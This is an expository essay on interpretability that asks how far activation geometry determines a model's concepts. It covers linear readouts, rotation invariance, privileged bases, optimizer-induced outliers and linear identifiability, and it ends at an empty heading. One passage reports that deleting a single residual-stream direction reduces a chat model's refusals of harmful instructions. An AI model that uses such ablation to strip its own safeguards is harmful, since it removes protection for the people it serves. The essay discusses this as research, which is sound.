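# How far the geometry of a model's activations determines its concepts

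## What does it mean to read a model's concepts from its activations?

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Much of it relies on activation geometry, meaning the directions, angles, distances and clusters that a network's internal states form over many inputs. Researchers use this geometry to infer which concepts the network has. For example, they report that a chatbot represents honesty or refusal as a particular direction. The underdetermination argument against such inferences is that the geometry determines a set of concepts only after someone has chosen how to interpret it, and that several interpretations may fit equally well.

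### From activations to concepts

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list. The list that one layer computes for one input is an activation. A list of *d* numbers gives the position of a point in a space with *d* dimensions, so we can ask geometrical questions about activations, such as which inputs have activations that are close together, or what the angle is between two activations.

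Most current language models are transformers, and in a transformer a layer adds to the running list instead of replacing it. This running list is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe it as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to. For one layer:

state after the layer = state before it + attention output + MLP output

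Attention mostly moves information from one word's position to another's, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately.

A direction in this space is also a list of *d* numbers. To measure how far an activation *h* lies along a direction *v*, we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the products: *v*₁*h*₁ + *v*₂*h*₂ + …. The linear representation hypothesis is that a concept corresponds to such a direction, and that this sum tracks how strongly the concept is present. In its strong version, every activation is roughly a weighted sum of concept directions. Barez and colleagues cite enough counterexamples to treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

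Chat models refuse many harmful requests, for example, and in 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues traced this behaviour to a single direction in the residual stream. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that when they deleted that direction from the activations, refusals of harmful instructions became rarer while general capabilities survived. Researchers often find such directions by averaging the activations for each of two contrasting sets of prompts and subtracting one average from the other. Deleting the direction is an intervention, which means changing an activation during a run to observe the effect on the output. According to *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026), if one direction controls a behaviour, adding the direction should bring the behaviour on and removing it should suppress it.

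This section is about claims such as "The model represents refusal along this direction." Connecting a point in space to a word like "refusal" requires a readout, which is any function that turns an activation into a verdict or a value. For example, a readout could check whether the activation's coordinates sum to more than 3. Some readouts are part of the model, since its later layers also compute things from the activation, and others come from researchers. A probe is a readout that a researcher trains by collecting activations for inputs with known labels and fitting a function, often a simple statistical classifier, that predicts the label from the activation.

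Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts, and they allow that some concepts in a network may have no human name. The underdetermination argument requires only a less demanding definition, in which a concept is a way of sorting inputs, or a variable with values. Allen (2021), in *Neural Networks and Denotation*, uses a version of this definition in which a property is the set of inputs that have it. A model's ontology is the set of concepts it uses to divide up its subject matter.

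Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, complain that researchers use "feature" both for an item inside the model and for the thing it stands for. Philosophers call the first the vehicle and the second the content. The direction that Arditi's group found is a vehicle, and refusal is its supposed content. Activation geometry describes vehicles in great detail, but what determines their content is an open question.

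### Four words at the corners of a square

A hypothetical network has a vocabulary of four words and a layer that computes two numbers for each word. These numbers place the words at the corners of a square. The last three columns each show the result of applying a different readout to the same points.

| Word | Activation | First coordinate positive? | Second coordinate positive? | Product positive? |
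|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 1) | yes | yes | yes |
| dogs | (1, −1) | yes | no | no |
| stone | (−1, 1) | no | yes | no |
| stones | (−1, −1) | no | no | yes |

Reading the first coordinate gives animacy, the difference between animals and things, and reading the second gives grammatical number. Multiplying the two coordinates gives the class {dog, stones}, for which English has no word. All three readings use the same four points in the same positions.

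The product seems like cheating, and the obvious fix is to allow only linear readouts. A linear readout multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds the results and checks whether the sum exceeds a threshold: *w*₁*x* + *w*₂*y* > *t*. Four words can be labeled "yes" or "no" in 16 ways, and a linear readout can produce 14 of them. Two give every word the same label, four label only one word "yes", four label all but one "yes", and four label one side of the square "yes" (the animate, inanimate, singular or plural words).

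No linear readout can produce the labelling {dog, stones} or its opposite, {dogs, stone}. Suppose one picked out only dog and stones. Then *w*₁ + *w*₂ and −*w*₁ − *w*₂ would both have to exceed *t*, and adding them gives 0 > 2*t*, so *t* is negative. But dogs and stone must not pass the threshold, so *w*₁ − *w*₂ and −*w*₁ + *w*₂ are both at most *t*, and adding those gives 0 ≤ 2*t*, so *t* cannot be negative. The same steps with the pairs exchanged rule out {dogs, stone}.

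Restricting readouts to linear ones removes the odd class but still leaves six concepts that fit the points perfectly, if we count a label and its opposite as the same concept and exclude the useless one that groups all four words together. The six are animacy, number, and four concepts that each separate one word from the other three. For instance, the readout *x* + *y* > 1 picks out only dog.

Distances help a little. Each word lies 2 units from the words at the neighbouring corners and about 2.83 units from the word diagonally opposite, so dog is farther from stones than from dogs. Someone who thinks that members of a concept should lie close together therefore has a reason to reject {dog, stones}. But that rule for accepting readouts doesn't follow from the four points, and it doesn't help to choose between animacy and number, because dog is exactly as close to dogs as to stone.

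### The argument in steps

The square is a toy, but the argument it illustrates is general.

1. A model's activation geometry is compatible with many readouts.
2. Different readouts yield different concepts.
3. Nothing in the geometry itself marks one readout as the right one.
4. So a claim to have recovered the model's concepts from its activation geometry needs a further premise, which picks out a readout or a class of readouts.

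Even a small set of activations allows many readouts. If 20 inputs have 20 different activations, there are 2²⁰ ways to sort them into two groups, a little over a million, and some function of the activations produces each one. Most of these functions are uninteresting, but we already need a standard to say which ones are interesting.

Some researchers define representation in a way that almost directly implies that different readouts yield different concepts. *Readout Representation* (2025) defines an activation as representing a signal exactly when the readout returns that signal from it, so the same activation may represent something else under a different readout. Allen defines content relative to a chosen "observer model", which is a probe, and a chosen threshold for how well it must perform. A group of neurons denotes a property if some observer predicts the property from them with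 a score above the threshold, and one group can denote several properties at once.

Allen's chess experiment shows how much the two choices matter. A network with three layers of 128 neurons took a chess position and predicted which piece a human player would move. Allen trained three observers to determine from its activations whether White was ahead in material. On test positions, the linear observer was right 77% of the time and the two more complex ones 81%. Allen counts the linear result as high accuracy, but White was ahead in 76% of the positions, so an observer that always answered "yes" would have done nearly as well. With a threshold of 80%, the activations denote material advantage only to the two complex observers. With a threshold of 75%, they denote it to all three, but always answering "yes" would also pass.

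The main dispute is over the claim that nothing in the geometry singles out one readout as right. An opponent can point out that a trained model's activations are more than a cloud of points, because training produced them, an architecture constrains them, and later layers compute with them. A defender can accept all of this and reply that these are facts about something besides the geometry, so anyone who appeals to them is supplying the further premise that the conclusion requires. On this reading the argument is fairly modest, since it allows that the further premise may be available and even easy to find.

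If dog and stone had the same activation, no readout could tell them apart at that layer. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) defines encoding without mentioning readouts. Under its definition, an activation encodes a property if the two share more than some minimum of mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Activations can therefore be used to rule out concepts and to establish that information is present, but it is difficult to choose among the many concepts that pass this test.

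The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that incompatible theories can fit all the available evidence equally well. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply this problem to interpretability. They point out that when a linear probe tells positive from negative sentiment with 95% accuracy, many other directions may do about as well, and the probe may be relying on something that only correlates with sentiment. Its accuracy therefore doesn't show that it has found "the" sentiment direction. They recommend describing the equivalence class, which is the set of explanations that the evidence cannot tell apart, and then looking for evidence that would shrink it. They compare the situation to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

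Sparse autoencoders are meant to find concepts without labels, which avoids choosing a readout but still requires choosing the algorithm's objective. They rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and researchers then inspect the directions. Joshi and colleagues note that if the objective only rewards accurate reconstruction, one can scramble the learned coordinates in any reversible way, unscramble them before reconstructing, and get exactly the same score. A coordinate that stood for speech in one solution may therefore mix speech and music in another. Rewarding sparsity rules out some solutions, but several sparse ones can still score about equally well. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) draw the same conclusion in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* and call such features "underdetermined" as mechanisms.

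### Decodable, used, uniquely correct

"The model represents refusal along this direction" can mean at least three things: that refusal can be decoded from the activations, that the model uses this information, or that refusal along this direction is on the one correct list of the model's concepts. These claims need different evidence, and much confusion comes from using evidence for one to support another.

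A concept is decodable if some readout from a stated family can recover it to within a stated error, so whether a concept counts as decodable depends on which readouts are allowed. In their review *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) give the example of the retina, whose signals contain information about which object a person is looking at, but in a form that only a very complicated decoder could extract. Neuroscientists therefore usually say that objects are represented in later brain areas, where a linear decoder is enough. The review compares the retina's signals to an encrypted file, which is readable only with the key. A probe's success may also come partly from its own training, which researchers check using control tasks with random labels.

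Neuroscientists encountered the weakness of decodability claims when they tried to read word meanings from brain scans. *Does the brain represent words?* (2018) objects that claims of "semantic representation" based on such decoding "wildly overgenerate": the term would apply to almost any brain activity that predicts some aspect of the stimulus vaguely related to meaning.

*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* defines a model as using a property if intervening to change the property's value changes the distribution of the model's outputs. Suppose the next layer of the four-word network chooses between "runs" and "run" using only the second coordinate. The model then uses number. Animacy is as decodable as before but doesn't affect the output, so it is a feature of the activations but not, in this respect, of the model.

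Real networks also show a gap between what probes can read and what the model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, on the task of counting objects. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the vectors for patches that contained objects, but replacing those vectors with others did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing the vectors changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. The middle-layer result is weaker evidence of a gap, because other kinds of probe might have recovered more than the ones the researchers tried.

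The claim that only one inventory of concepts is correct is stronger than the claim that the model uses those concepts. In the four-word network, one inventory contains two concepts, animacy and number, and its rule for the verb is "if singular, then *runs*". Another contains four concepts, one for each word, and its rule is "if dog or stone, then *runs*". Both describe every activation and output correctly. Swapping one word's activation for another's during a run would not distinguish them either, because both predict the same verb after every swap. Evidence that the model uses the second coordinate is therefore compatible with both inventories.

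Sparse autoencoders raise this problem in practice. They find more or fewer features, at a finer or coarser grain, depending on the settings experimenters choose, and nobody has a principled way to decide between the results. Many researchers see this as a sign that they have yet to find the true decomposition. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one. They think a decomposition of a network should be judged by how well it supports understanding, prediction and control for a given purpose, just as biologists study cells, organs and whole organisms without asking which level is the real one. If Williams and colleagues are right, no inventory is uniquely correct, and no experiment could show otherwise.

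The evidence about refusal supports a weaker claim than the usual wording suggests. According to Joshi and colleagues, a probe that predicts refusal shows that refusal is decodable from the layer probed, and a successful intervention shows that changing the activations there changes refusal under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that anyone has found *the* refusal mechanism. Barez and colleagues add that other structures in the same model may also carry refusal and have gone unnoticed.

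Overstatement of this kind seems to be common. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. The figure depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes", which the annotators treated as strong causal claims but some researchers may use loosely. Joshi and colleagues blame unsettled terminology more than unreliable findings. They also describe the limit in terms of underdetermination, writing that the available evidence identifies a class of internal structures, "not a unique ontology of concepts". The main candidates for a premise that would narrow this class are the model's architecture, a preference for simple readouts, how the model causally uses its own activations, and the structure of the relations among those activations.

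## Do the coordinate axes of activation space mean anything?

In the four-word network, the first coordinate gave animacy and the second gave number, so each axis seemed to represent a concept. If real models worked this way, we would have a reason to prefer, among all the readouts that fit, those that read a single coordinate, which is the premise the underdetermination argument requires. This premise mostly fails for the residual stream of a transformer, because we can rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get a model with exactly the same outputs.

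### Turning the square

Suppose we rotate the square of words clockwise by 45°. A point at (*x*, *y*) moves to ((*x* + *y*)/√2, (*y* − *x*)/√2), which puts dog at (√2, 0), dogs at (0, −√2), stone at (0, √2) and stones at (−√2, 0). The first coordinate is now positive for dog, zero for dogs and stone, and negative for stones, so it no longer gives animacy. The second coordinate likewise no longer gives number.

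The next layer chose between "runs" and "run" using only the old second coordinate, with weights of 0 and 1 on the two coordinates. If we change both weights to 1/√2, the layer recovers the old second coordinate and picks the same verb for every word, so the two networks differ only internally.

A choice of axes is called a basis. Switching from one set of perpendicular axes to another means multiplying every activation by an orthogonal matrix *Q*, whose transpose *Q*ᵀ undoes it, so that *QQ*ᵀ = *I*. *Q* is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, and it preserves all lengths.

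### Why a transformer's outputs survive a rotation

A transformer rescales the residual stream before each attention or MLP block reads it. Many current models do this with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root-mean-square size:

RMSNorm(*x*) = *x* / RMS(*x*), where RMS(*x*) = √((*x*₁² + … + *x*_d²)/*d*)

RMS(*x*) is the length of *x* divided by √*d*, and a rotation doesn't change lengths. If we write activations as rows and multiply by matrices on the right, it follows that

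RMSNorm(*xQ*) = *xQ* / RMS(*xQ*) = *xQ* / RMS(*x*) = RMSNorm(*x*)*Q*

Rotating and then normalising therefore gives the same result as normalising and then rotating. We can now rotate the whole model:

1. The embedding matrix gives each word its initial vector. We multiply this matrix by *Q*, so the stream starts as *xQ* instead of *x*.
2. Normalisation produces RMSNorm(*x*)*Q*.
3. We replace every matrix *W*_in that reads from the stream with *Q*ᵀ*W*_in. The block then receives RMSNorm(*x*)*QQ*ᵀ*W*_in = RMSNorm(*x*)*W*_in, exactly as before, and computes the same things with it.
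4. We replace every matrix *W*_out that writes to the stream with *W*_out*Q*. Where the block used to add *z*, it now adds *zQ*, and the new state is *xQ* + *zQ* = (*x* + *z*)*Q*.
5. The same *Q* works at every layer. The final matrix, which turns the last state into scores for the next word, also reads from the stream, so it gets a *Q*ᵀ too and the scores are identical.

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved this as a theorem and called the property computational invariance.

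Two details of real models complicate the rotation argument. RMSNorm usually ends by multiplying each coordinate by its own learned gain, and stretching coordinates by different amounts does not commute with a rotation. But a reading matrix always comes next, so we can multiply the gains into that matrix and set them all to 1. Some models, including GPT-2, use LayerNorm instead, which also subtracts the mean of the coordinates from each one. Ashkboos and colleagues move this subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream. The mean is then already zero before normalisation, so LayerNorm reduces to RMSNorm.

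If the gains stay where they are, we have much less freedom to change the coordinates. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proved that in an RMSNorm model we can then only reorder the coordinates and flip the signs of some of them. A LayerNorm model allows only reordering and a flip of all the signs at once. The proof for RMSNorm assumes that no two coordinates have the same gains throughout the network, which held in all five public checkpoints that Sweeney examined. The restriction comes from how the weights happen to be stored, since folding the gains of an RMSNorm model into the neighbouring weights changes neither the outputs nor the residual stream. It therefore doesn't show that the gains give the axes a meaning.

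Engineers already use the freedom to rotate. Storing an activation in 4 bits per number leaves only 16 possible values for each coordinate. If one coordinate is far larger than the rest, a scale wide enough to include it rounds the others to almost nothing. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) solves this by rotating the stream with a matrix whose entries all have the same size, which spreads each large value over every coordinate. The rotation doesn't reduce performance, and the rounding afterwards reduces it only slightly. A 4-bit version of LLaMA-2 70B kept 99% of the original's performance on a set of standard tasks. Other methods shrink a model by rotating it so that unimportant directions line up with the axes, then deleting those coordinates. *Output-Aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (Thrash, Chen and Kolouri, 2026) refines this approach by also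 estimating how much the output depends on each direction.

### Neurons have axes of their own

The proof works because each operation on the residual stream either treats all directions alike or has a matrix next to it that can absorb the rotation. This argument fails inside an MLP block. The block's first matrix produces a new list of numbers, called neurons, and the block then applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

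ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) clockwise by 45°, we get (0, −√2), which ReLU turns into (0, 0), and rotating back leaves (0, 0). The rotation has changed the result, and no later matrix can turn (0, 0) into (1, 0). Researchers call the neuron axes a privileged basis, meaning that something about the network makes them different from other directions. We can still reorder the neurons without changing what the network computes, but we can't mix them. In QuaRot, Ashkboos and colleagues could not spread large values across neurons just by editing weights, so they added a rotation that the model performs each time it runs.

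A privileged axis need not have its own concept. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, examined a two-layer transformer trained on sequences of brackets, whose first MLP block has 256 neurons. About 220,000 sampled inputs switched these neurons on and off in 67,313 different combinations. McCann concluded that the block spreads its computation over many neurons rather than assigning one feature to each. The architecture gives us a reason to look at single neurons, but we have to test whether they are interpretable.

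### Outliers that the theory does not predict

Some coordinates of the residual stream take far larger values than others, which we wouldn't expect if its axes were arbitrary. Tim Dettmers reported that in large transformers a few coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, later found the same effect in a model with 200 million parameters. Between 20 and 60 of its 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values in a typical layer.

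They also used a test that needs no threshold. If features lie along random directions, each feature spreads over all the coordinates, so the coordinates of an activation should follow a bell curve. Kurtosis, a measure of how much extreme values dominate, is 3 for a bell curve. It was far above 3 in the trained model but almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the same activations, so the large values do line up with the axes.

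To find the cause of the outliers, Elhage and colleagues then replaced LayerNorm with a version that treats every direction alike, but the outliers remained. Another possible cause was the limited precision of computer arithmetic, which might favour keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. But rotating a trained model barely changed its loss. They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers, and these learned as well as the ordinary model. When all layers shared one rotation, the outliers appeared in the axes the layers computed in and not in those of the stream. When each layer had a different rotation, the outliers nearly disappeared.

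This left Adam, the standard algorithm for updating weights during training. Adam scales each weight's update separately, dividing it by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradient has been. On the first step, it moves every weight that has a nonzero gradient by about the same amount. A gradient of (1, 0) therefore produces a step of length 1, but the same gradient rotated by 45° is about (0.71, 0.71) and produces a step of (1, 1), which is 1.41 long. In plain gradient descent, the length of the step doesn't depend on the gradient's direction. Elhage and colleagues reached Adam by elimination and blamed it only tentatively. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a follow-up that compares Adam with gradient descent, makes the claim more firmly in its title.

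Newer optimisers offer another test. Muon works on a whole matrix of averaged gradients *M* and replaces it with (*MM*ᵀ)^(−1/2)*M*. If we rotate the stream, the *M* of a writing matrix becomes *MQ*, but *MQ*(*MQ*)ᵀ is still *MM*ᵀ, so the update is simply the old one multiplied by *Q*. Muon should therefore have no reason to favour the axes. The evidence so far points that way without settling the matter:

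- According to *Survey of Optimizers* (2026), Park and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens using Muon, and it withstood 4-bit rounding much better than a model trained with Adam. They also changed the normalisation and the embedding, so the optimiser's own share is unknown.
- *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) reports lower activation kurtosis with Muon than with Adam on four benchmarks. The differences were small, and on at least one other benchmark Muon's kurtosis was slightly higher.

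Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026) point out in *ARO* that developers often keep Adam for the embedding and output matrices. The embedding writes directly to the residual stream, so a model trained mostly with Muon could still inherit some of Adam's bias toward the coordinate axes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the large models pretrained with Muon, so findings about outliers in models trained with Adam may not carry over to them.

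The outliers do little to support the idea that axes carry concepts. They make some coordinates of the residual stream statistically unusual, but the models that Elhage and colleagues trained without outliers performed just as well.

### Are separately trained models rotations of one another?

The theorem is about models that someone has deliberately rotated. If the basis is arbitrary, models that start from different random weights should also end up in different bases. McCann tested this on the bracket model and on nine versions of Pythia-70m, a small language model with 512 coordinates in its residual stream. The nine versions had the same architecture and training data but different random seeds.

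McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one model's activations and applied it to other models. Reconstructions were scored by explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction, 0 for always guessing the average activation, and negative for anything worse. The autoencoder reconstructed the other models' activations very poorly. McCann then ran the same inputs through the first model and a second one, rotated the second model's activations to match the first's as closely as possible, and applied the autoencoder again. The ranges below cover different points in the Pythia models.

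| Measure | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Average correlation of a feature's activity across two models | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| Features with a correlation above 0.5 | 0 to 8% | 15 to 51% |

McCann takes the impressive first row to show that feature dictionaries are universal up to rotation. The other two rows, which compare how strongly each dictionary feature responds to the same text in the two models, give much weaker support. A correlation of 0.44 means that a feature's activity in one model accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in its activity in the other. At most half of the features, and at some points only 15%, passed the lenient threshold of 0.5. The bracket models did somewhat better, with average correlations of 0.27 to 0.74 after rotation.

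One of McCann's controls may explain why the rows conflict. In the bracket model, the dictionary explained 94 to 98% of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. It explained 98 to 99% of the variance in other models' activations after rotation. A rotation that matches only the overall shape of two clouds of points could therefore restore most of the reconstruction score without matching individual features.

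McCann also argues that the fitted rotations are indistinguishable from random ones. A random rotation in *d* dimensions is about √(2*d*) away from no rotation at all, which is 32.00 for *d* = 512, and the fitted ones averaged 31.99. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all rotations in a space this large are about that far away. McCann also compared eigenvalues, which describe the angles a rotation turns through. That test is more informative, and it too showed no difference from chance. Still, the fit is well determined only in directions where the activations vary a lot. In other directions, noise determines the rotation, which would also make it look random.

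Another result is hard to reconcile with random rotations. McCann trained a separate dictionary on each Pythia model and looked for each feature's closest match in another model's dictionary. The matches had an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93, where 1 means the same direction. If the bases were unrelated, the best match among some 4,000 directions in 512 dimensions would typically have a cosine below 0.2. McCann explains this by saying that the dictionaries write in matching directions but read from a rotated frame. However, a dictionary writes its reconstructions in the same coordinates as the activations it reads, so a rotation should affect both reading and writing. Perhaps the dictionaries started from the same initial values and many of their directions hardly moved during training.

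The models also aren't simply rotated copies of each other. The theorem uses one *Q* for the whole network, but McCann fitted a separate rotation at each point. When McCann tried to align the weights of the bracket models using a shared rotation and every other symmetry of the architecture, the worst remaining error was over 250 times the limit set in advance. Predictions about which components mattered in one model also correlated only 0.52 to 0.69 with measurements in another. The experiment supports the claim that separately trained models don't share axes much more strongly than the claim that they share everything else.

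### Choosing the axes in advance

If the basis makes no difference to a model, an experimenter should be able to pick one before training. Oskin tried this in *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) with 12-layer transformers of about 125 million parameters. Oskin found that in ordinary models of this kind, the early and middle layers work in directions nearly perpendicular to the read-out, the set of directions that the final matrix uses to score the next word. Oskin calls this part of the computation the "concept phase" and calls the directions it uses a "frame".

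Oskin trained a model with a fixed rotation inserted halfway through the network. A penalty pushed the first six layers away from the read-out and the last six towards it. The 25 runs used 13 different rotations. Eight of these rotations mixed all the coordinates, and the other five only swapped coordinates in pairs and flipped signs. The theorem did not guarantee the outcome, because the network could not fully absorb the rotations that mixed all the coordinates, partly because one matrix served as both embedding and read-out.

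No rotation stood out. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the 25 runs scored between 0.226 and 0.287, with an average of 0.263. Ordinary models that trained successfully averaged 0.266. Twelve of the thirteen rotations had only one run each, and the thirteenth had the rest. Large differences between frames are therefore unlikely, but the experiment could easily miss small ones. Oskin also left out two runs as training failures, one that diverged and one that was stopped early. Ordinary training failed more often, with only five of nine runs succeeding, compared with seven of eight for a rotation that mixed all the coordinates and nine of nine for one that only swapped pairs.

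In another experiment, Oskin chose a random basis and added a penalty for correlations between coordinates in that basis. In the seven of eight runs that succeeded, the sum of the squared correlations was 3 to 28 times smaller in the chosen basis than in others. Performance suffered only slightly. The LAMBADA score stayed at 0.265, and the score on a grammar test was 0.796, just below the 0.800 of the worst successful ordinary model. Oskin suggests that developers could train models in a shared basis to make them easier to compare. However, uncorrelated axes aren't necessarily meaningful, and the experiment did not try to attach a concept to each axis.

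Oskin also compared two ordinary models trained from different seeds, after rotating one so that their read-outs lined up as well as possible. Their concept-phase frames were still 89.7° apart on average, which is about what random frames gave (91.4°) and far more than the roughly 20° between repeated measurements within one model. This difference goes beyond a free choice of axes, because rotating a whole model moves its read-out and its concepts together. If the two models differed only by a rotation, lining up the read-outs should have lined up the concepts as well. The read-outs matched imperfectly and this was a single pair of models, but the result fits McCann's failure to align the weights.

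### What a rotation leaves alone

Rotation freedom rules out claims such as "coordinate 17 of the residual stream represents refusal." Sweeney notes that coordinate 17 in one model can be minus coordinate 203 in another that computes exactly the same function. When Sweeney relabelled a model's coordinates in this way, and its steering vectors to match, the vectors had the same effects to within 0.0001, but the new list of the ten largest coordinates had no entries in common with the old one.

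Claims about directions remain true after a rotation, provided that the direction is rotated along with the activations. The value of an activation *h* along a direction *v* is *hv*ᵀ. After a rotation *Q*, it is (*hQ*)(*vQ*)ᵀ = *hQQ*ᵀ*v*ᵀ = *hv*ᵀ. The refusal direction that Arditi's group found would have different coordinates in a rotated copy of the model, but deleting it would have the same effect. Every other readout also has a rotated counterpart, so rotating the square of words doesn't settle whether it represents animacy and number or four separate words.

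Rotation also preserves distances, because *xQ* − *yQ* = (*x* − *y*)*Q* has the same length as *x* − *y*. It therefore preserves angles and clusters too. In *Privacy from Symmetry*, Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues (2026) used secret rotations to hide a user's text from the company running the model. The user's computer rotates the activations before sending them, and the server computes with correspondingly rotated weights. In the attacks they tried, the share of words that appeared among the attacker's top ten guesses fell from over 35% to at most 1.3%. But the server can still compute the length of each activation and the distance between any two, and they warn that stronger attacks might exploit this. Hiding those quantities as well would require a change of coordinates that stretches the space.

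## Are angles and distances between activations facts about the model?

Rotations preserve every angle and distance, but a change of coordinates that stretches the space can change both. At the last step of a language model, where it scores possible next words, we can stretch the space however we like and adjust the weights so that every score stays the same. The model's behaviour alone therefore doesn't determine the angles between its final activations. The architecture allows less stretching elsewhere in the network, so whether angles and distances are facts about the model depends partly on where we measure them.

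### Stretching the output space

A model's vocabulary consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model stores a vector, *u*, for each token. It scores the token by multiplying each entry of *u* by the corresponding entry of *h*, the final activation for the text so far, and adding the products. With both vectors written as columns, this score is *h*ᵀ*u*. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

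Take any invertible matrix *A*. Replace every *h* by *Ah* and every *u* by *A*⁻ᵀ*u*, where *A*⁻ᵀ is the inverse of *A*, transposed. The new score is

(*Ah*)ᵀ(*A*⁻ᵀ*u*) = *h*ᵀ*A*ᵀ*A*⁻ᵀ*u* = *h*ᵀ*u*

so nothing about the output changes. A rotation is the special case in which *A*⁻ᵀ equals *A*. A matrix that isn't a rotation can change the geometry drastically. Here is what happens with *A* = [[1, 1], [0, 0.1]]:

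| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First context, *h*₁ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Second context, *h*₂ | (0, 1) | (1, 0.1) |
| Token, *u* | (2, 3) | (2, 10) |
| Score of the token in the first context | 2 | 2 |
| Score of the token in the second context | 3 | 3 |
| Cosine between the contexts | 0 | 0.995 |
| Distance between the contexts | 1.41 | 0.10 |

Two context vectors that were at right angles now point in almost the same direction, but the model's predictions are exactly the same as before. The hidden activations of a network with two linear layers can also be changed in this way without changing its output.

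The same matrix moves the four words from the corners of the square to dog (2, 0.1), dogs (0, −0.1), stone (0, 0.1) and stones (−2, −0.1). Dogs and stone were at opposite corners but are now 0.2 apart, while every other pair is at least 2 apart. Someone who expects the members of a concept to lie close together would now choose {dogs, stone} as a concept, although they would have rejected it in the original square.

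Stretching the activations by *A* does not change what a linear readout can compute, because replacing its weights *w* with *A*⁻ᵀ*w* gives every word the same value as before. A linear readout can therefore still produce the same 14 labellings, and {dogs, stone} is still not one of them. Stretching invalidates the argument from closeness but not the argument from linear separability.

### What identical behaviour does fix

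Could two models make identical predictions and differ by more than a matrix *A*? Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that under a fairly mild condition they could not, at least in the final activations. The proof is short:

1. For two tokens *a* and *b*, the softmax total cancels when we divide one probability by the other. The logarithm of the ratio is (*u*ₐ − *u*_b)ᵀ*h*.
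2. If a second model with vectors *u*′ and *h*′ gives the same probabilities, then (*u*′ₐ − *u*′_b)ᵀ*h*′ = (*u*ₐ − *u*_b)ᵀ*h* for every context.
3. Choose *d* pairs of tokens, where *d* is the length of the vectors, and put the differences into the columns of two matrices, *L* for the first model and *L*′ for the second. Then *L*′ᵀ*h*′ = *L*ᵀ*h*.
4. If both matrices are invertible, *h*′ = (*L*′ᵀ)⁻¹*L*ᵀ*h*. The two models' activations differ by one fixed invertible matrix.

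The condition in the last step, called diversity, requires at least *d* + 1 tokens whose vectors differ in enough independent directions. Language models usually have far more tokens than dimensions, so the condition isn't hard to meet. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) treats it as a condition on the model more than on the data, roughly that the final matrix has full rank.

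*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) describes what happens when diversity fails. Suppose that activations have three coordinates but all token vectors share the same third entry. The third coordinate of the activation *h* then adds the same amount to every score, and softmax cancels it. That coordinate could be any function of the text without affecting the predictions. The paper proves that two models give the same probabilities exactly when the parts of their vectors that affect those probabilities are related by an invertible linear map. This holds even if the two models' activations have different numbers of coordinates.

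Suppose a linear function of a model's activation for a text alone predicts how strongly the model would favour "yes" over "no" if we appended the question "Is the text written in English?" Marconato and colleagues show that, if the relevant directions lie in the part of the space that affects the scores, every model with the same next-token probabilities also has such a function. Whether the function exists is therefore a fact about the model's behaviour, and doesn't depend on how we define angles between activations.

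These theorems require exactly equal probabilities, which separately trained models never have. The proof also relies on probability ratios, which are sensitive to rare tokens. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion, their predictions barely differ in practice, but the logarithm of a ratio involving that token shifts by 6.9.

The experiments suggest that something like the theorem still holds. When Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, the activations of different models were much closer to being linearly related at the final layer than at three earlier layers. In smaller image models, the match improved with more data and more hidden units. The proof covers only the final layer, so the weaker match in earlier layers is unsurprising.

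Researchers often plot activations along the directions of greatest variation and see parallel lines for related words. Marconato and colleagues point out that the model's behaviour doesn't explain this pattern. If the parts of the activations that don't affect the scores were large, they would hide it. Presumably those parts are small in practice, which suggests that training or architecture narrows the possibilities further than behaviour does.

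### Choosing an inner product

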